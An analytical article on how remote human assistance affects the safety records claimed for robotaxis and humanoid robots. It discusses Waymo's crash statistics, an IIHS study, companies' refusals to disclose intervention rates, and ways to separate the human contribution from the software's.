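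Senator Markey's office (2026) announced on 31 March that he was working on a federal bill on remote operators and would introduce it soon. The bill would set standards for the operators' location and qualifications, limit the delay in their connection to the vehicle, and require companies to report on the operators' work. He also asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's practices. The announcement included no proposal on who is liable when an operator gives bad advice.

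Senator Markey had already introduced a separate measure, the AV Safety Data Act, in January. According to his office, it would make companies report the miles their vehicles drive, their unplanned stops and certain injuries. Those figures would show how often cars get stuck, but not how often a person got one moving again. The reporting requirements in the promised bill would be its most valuable part for a regulator checking a claim of credit for human fallback, if they covered the number of requests, the share that staff answered in time and the share of answers that were wrong.

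## Whether a safety record belongs to the machine or the whole operation

A crash rate measured while remote staff are on duty describes a whole operation: the software, the car, the people who answer its calls, and the company's decisions about where and when to drive. A good enough record can settle an operation-level claim, such as "this robotaxi service injures fewer people per mile than human drivers do", without settling an automation-level claim about the software working alone, such as "this software would injure fewer people per mile even if nobody answered its calls".

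A passenger taking a robotaxi today needs to know only whether the whole operation is safe, because the risk of the ride already includes whatever good or harm the staff on duty do. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, likewise asks whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together.

A regulator deciding whether a service may continue unchanged can also rely on the operation's record. If the company wants to change the operation, the regulator needs more evidence, because the record describes the old arrangement. For example, the company might want to double the number of cars per assistant, move into a city with patchy mobile coverage, or license its software to a carmaker whose customers have no control centre to help them.

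### Waymo's crash comparison

Waymo publishes a running comparison between its cars and human drivers. By the end of June 2026 it covered 271.3 million "rider-only" miles, meaning miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected at the human rate | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
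| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The crash counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals come from a Poisson calculation on those counts. This calculation treats the human rate as exact, so the intervals account for chance but not for errors in the benchmark.

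The benchmark comes from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and it adjusts the human injury rate upward because drivers fail to report about 32 per cent of injury crashes. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the result shows that Waymo's service is safer than average driving, but not that it is safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo has used the same methods in peer-reviewed papers, the latest of which covered 56.7 million miles.

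Outside researchers reached a similar conclusion with a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written accounts of driverless crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes over about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 0.32 times the human rate (95 per cent interval, 0.25 to 0.40).

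Neither comparison separates out remote assistance. Waymo does not regard its agents as drivers, so a mile on which an agent gave advice still counts as rider-only. The company selects crashes by outcome, whether or not an agent was involved. When describing its operation, it calls remote assistance "part of the reason Waymo has been able to scale its operations safely", but it attributes the results to "the Waymo Driver", its name for the self-driving system.

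The federal crash data that both studies use can't fill the gap. The reporting form's field for operator type does not distinguish remote driving from remote assistance. Teoh and colleagues found that all the crashes with "none" in that field were Waymo's and all those listing only a remote operator were Cruise's, although Waymo uses remote assistance too. About 37 per cent of the Cruise crashes were possibly serious enough to report to the police, compared with 17 per cent of the Waymo crashes. Sorting these crashes by operator type therefore compares two companies, and could make it look as if remote operators are associated with worse crashes.

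### How much of the record could be remote help

Waymo's cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than the benchmark predicts, or about one fewer per 323,000 miles. If remote agents had prevented all of those crashes, the software alone would be no better than the average driver.

Remote help is very unlikely to explain most of Waymo's safety record. The largest reduction is in collisions with other vehicles at intersections, where Waymo counts 15 injury crashes against 404 expected. Many of these collisions develop within a second or two, and a remote agent takes several seconds to answer, so the cars must have done most of the braking and swerving themselves.

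Some crashes, though, depend on an earlier decision that a remote agent can influence, such as whether to enter the intersection. A mistaken remote command led one Waymo car to run a red light, and there could be many helpful commands that nobody outside the company has heard of. The record is therefore strong evidence that the software avoids collisions well in ordinary traffic, but weaker evidence about the unusual scenes in which it now asks for help.

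Remote help could also reduce how often other drivers rear-end Waymo cars, because an agent who gets a stopped car moving shortens the time it stands in the road. Waymo includes these crashes in its totals. Teoh and colleagues found that its cars were hit from behind 40 per cent less often than human-driven ones, but the interval for the ratio runs from 0.35 to 1.03, so the true rate could be about the same. If the cars had to wait longer for help, any advantage could shrink.

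Other parts of the operation also improve the figures, such as running cars with nobody inside. The Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted. Of those, 25 caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes in which the car was occupied. Putting fewer people at risk benefits the public, but it isn't evidence of better driving. Waymo replies that airbag deployments, which don't depend on whether anyone is in the car, fell by about as much as injury crashes.

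### What seven companies declined to disclose

Senator Markey asked the seven companies how often remote staff help the vehicles, per mile or per trip, and in what share of sessions a person's input changed the vehicle's plan, but none gave either figure.

Interiano answered for Aurora that the frequency varies and that the company is confident in its procedures. He described operational details as highly sensitive and offered a private briefing. The other six companies gave various reasons, or none:

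- Waymo called the figures trade secrets that would show competitors how its engineering is progressing. It also argued that the raw number of requests is not material to judging the software, because the car resolves the vast majority of them before an agent answers.
- May Mobility also claimed confidentiality. It added that its rate keeps changing and that companies have no standard way to measure it, so the numbers could mislead.
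- Nuro wrote that detailed public answers could create security weaknesses, compromise privacy or disclose proprietary information.
- Tesla skipped the question, and said in general terms that some answers would reveal trade secrets.
- Motional and Zoox described when their vehicles request help, but gave no rate and no specific reason for omitting it.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that frequent human help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy, and that the public should know how often it happens. Confidentiality may justify leaving that figure out of a public letter, but it is a poor reason to withhold it from a regulator who can protect it.

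Waymo and May Mobility make a reasonable argument about raw counts, but it addresses only the first half of the question. The share of sessions in which a person changed the vehicle's plan would be much more informative about the software. Waymo probably has that figure, since it logs every interaction and knows that most requests resolve themselves.

### What an intervention count measures

People use the word "intervention" for four different events, which are a request, an answer, a changed plan and a prevented crash. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 requests. The cars resolve 800 before anyone replies. Agents answer the other 200, confirming the car's plan in 180 cases and changing it in 20. Of those 20 changes, 19 get a car round an obstacle sooner and 1 prevents a collision. A journalist could truthfully report the number of interventions as 1,000, 200, 20 or 1.

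Published figures can differ widely for this reason. California requires companies with testing permits to report their disengagements, and Waymo (2019) reported one for every 11,017 miles in 2018. Cruise confirmed to CNBC in November 2023 that its robotaxis relied on human assistance every four to five miles. The two rates differ by a factor of more than 2,000.

The rates for help requests and disengagements come from different companies and years and, more importantly, count different things. A disengagement occurs when the self-driving mode switches off, either because the technology has failed or because a test driver has to take over for safety. The mode stays on when an agent answers a car's question, so a car could request help every five miles without ever disengaging. If it did disengage at Waymo's 2018 rate, it would make about 2,200 requests for every reported disengagement. A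 control-centre worker who describes a busy shift and a company that reports very few disengagements can therefore both be telling the truth.

Publishing the number of requests could also make the cars less safe. Koopman warns that such a metric is counterproductive if it pressures companies to minimise requests. A company can lower the number by improving its software or by having its cars proceed without help more often when the software is uncertain, and ranking companies by their number of requests would reward both.

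A high number of requests for help is still a reason to examine a company's emergency staffing, even if every car drives well. Koopman points out that the more cautiously a company programs its cars to ask for help, the more extra staff it may need in a power cut or an earthquake.

### Robots with a person behind them

A company can be right that its machine is safe even if it is wrong about whether it needs a person. In The Irish Times' *Why driverless vehicles just can't quit humans*, a column first published in the Financial Times in July 2025, Aurora's co-founder Sterling Anderson says of its driverless trucks, "There's nobody in the truck." Aurora began its commercial service in May 2025. A few weeks later it moved an observer into the driver's seat at the request of its manufacturing partner PACCAR, because the truck had prototype parts. Aurora maintained that the observer would not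 operate the truck and was not needed for safety. The column argues that human support is not a trick, but that companies should explain how it works.

With humanoid and other general-purpose robots, the disputed claim is usually about skill. Their makers first have to show that the robot can do a task such as folding a shirt, while a robotaxi company wants to show that its car can drive without hurting anyone.

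In October 2025 the robotics company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for the home. It told buyers that if NEO did not know how to do a chore, they could book a 1X employee to guide it remotely. Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal, who tried the robot before the launch, reported that a person wearing a virtual-reality headset had controlled it during every task she saw. The demonstration showed that NEO's hands and joints could do the chores, but not that its software could. 1X was open about the arrangement, but a viewer who saw only a clip of the robot loading a dishwasher could easily have credited the software with the operator's work.

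The second case is less certain. In December 2025, a video from Tesla's "Autonomy Visualized" event in Miami showed the company's humanoid robot, Optimus, knocking over bottles of water. It then raised both hands to its head, as if taking off a headset, and fell backwards. Many viewers concluded that a remote operator had removed a headset while still connected to the robot. The video alone doesn't prove this, since a robot that learns from recordings of human operators might reproduce their gestures.

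If the viewers were right, the operator was handing out the water rather than the software, which weakens a claim about what Optimus can do alone. The fall would be a safety problem whoever was in control, because a heavy machine toppled over in front of people when its operator stopped giving it sensible commands. Even a robot that does every chore by itself can be dangerous if it falls on a child, while one that depends on a person for skill can be safe if it stands still or sits down when the person disconnects.

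Remote operation also complicates any later claim about injuries. Suppose a company reports that its household robots have worked for 10,000 hours without hurting anyone. The usual statistical rule gives 95 per cent confidence that the injury rate is below 3 in 10,000 hours, or about one per 3,300 hours. But if people controlled the robots for 6,000 of those hours, only the other 4,000 are evidence about the software. The limit for the software alone rises to 3 in 4,000 hours, or about one injury per 1,300 hours. For a robot that works two hours a day, the record could not rule out an average of one injury in just under two years.

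### Separating the person's contribution

Operating hours are easy to divide between a person and the software when the person either controls the robot or doesn't. They are harder to divide when the person gives remote advice, because both contribute to the same decision.

Waymo already keeps logs, May Mobility records its agents' screens and writes each agent's proposals into the vehicle's log, and Aurora starts recording when a specialist opens the remote assistance tool. To show who contributed what, a log of requests and outcomes should also include what the car planned to do before the agent answered. The move was the agent's doing if the car planned to wait and the agent told it to go, but the agent may have added nothing if the car already planned to go and the agent agreed.

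Crash reports could include some of the same information. Teoh and colleagues want the federal form to show whether the software, a driver or a remote operator was in control just before impact, and to separate remote driving from remote assistance. They also want every company to report its mileage by month, location and type of operation. Waymo already lets researchers download a list of its crashes, and it could add a column showing whether an agent had advised the car in the minute before each one.

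Such a column would show crashes that followed advice, but not crashes that advice prevented, because prevented crashes are not on the list. Logs also omit help that nobody requested, which is another example of the human filter pitfall.

The simulator test for masking, which replays logged requests without the human agents' answers, can also correct a company's crash rate. Suppose engineers replay 100,000 requests and find 2 injury crashes with the answers and 12 without, so the agents prevented a net 10. If the cars make 1,000 requests per million miles, the agents prevent 0.1 injury crashes per million miles. Adding that to Waymo's actual rate of 0.67 gives 0.77 for the software alone, still about 80 per cent below the human benchmark of 3.77. At the same hypothetical request rate, agents would have to prevent an injury crash in about one of every 323 requests to account for all of Waymo's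 advantage. A company with good software may therefore gain more than it loses by publishing the result.

The pedestrians and drivers in a log reacted to what the real car did. When the simulated car does something else, engineers have to model how those people would have responded, and the method's result may depend on that model. The result also depends on what the car does when nobody replies. A car that stands still for an hour will cause few collisions in a simulation that ends after 30 seconds, but it may block a fire engine later. The company that runs the simulation also has an interest in the result, so a regulator would want to choose the sample of requests or repeat part of the work.

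A company could publish its measured crash rate with remote help next to an estimated rate without it, and give the number and length of stops in both cases. Readers could then see whether a low crash rate without help would mean more blocked roads. If the company also reported how many cars each remote agent covered and how quickly agents answered, readers would know the staffing behind the measured rate.

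The first rate would be more reliable, because Waymo can measure it over hundreds of millions of miles, while the second would come from a simulation whose errors nobody can fully express as a confidence interval. New software can change both rates, so an estimate from one release may not hold for the next. If a company wanted to cut its remote staff based on the second rate, a regulator could first let it try with a few cars on quiet streets and compare the results with the prediction.
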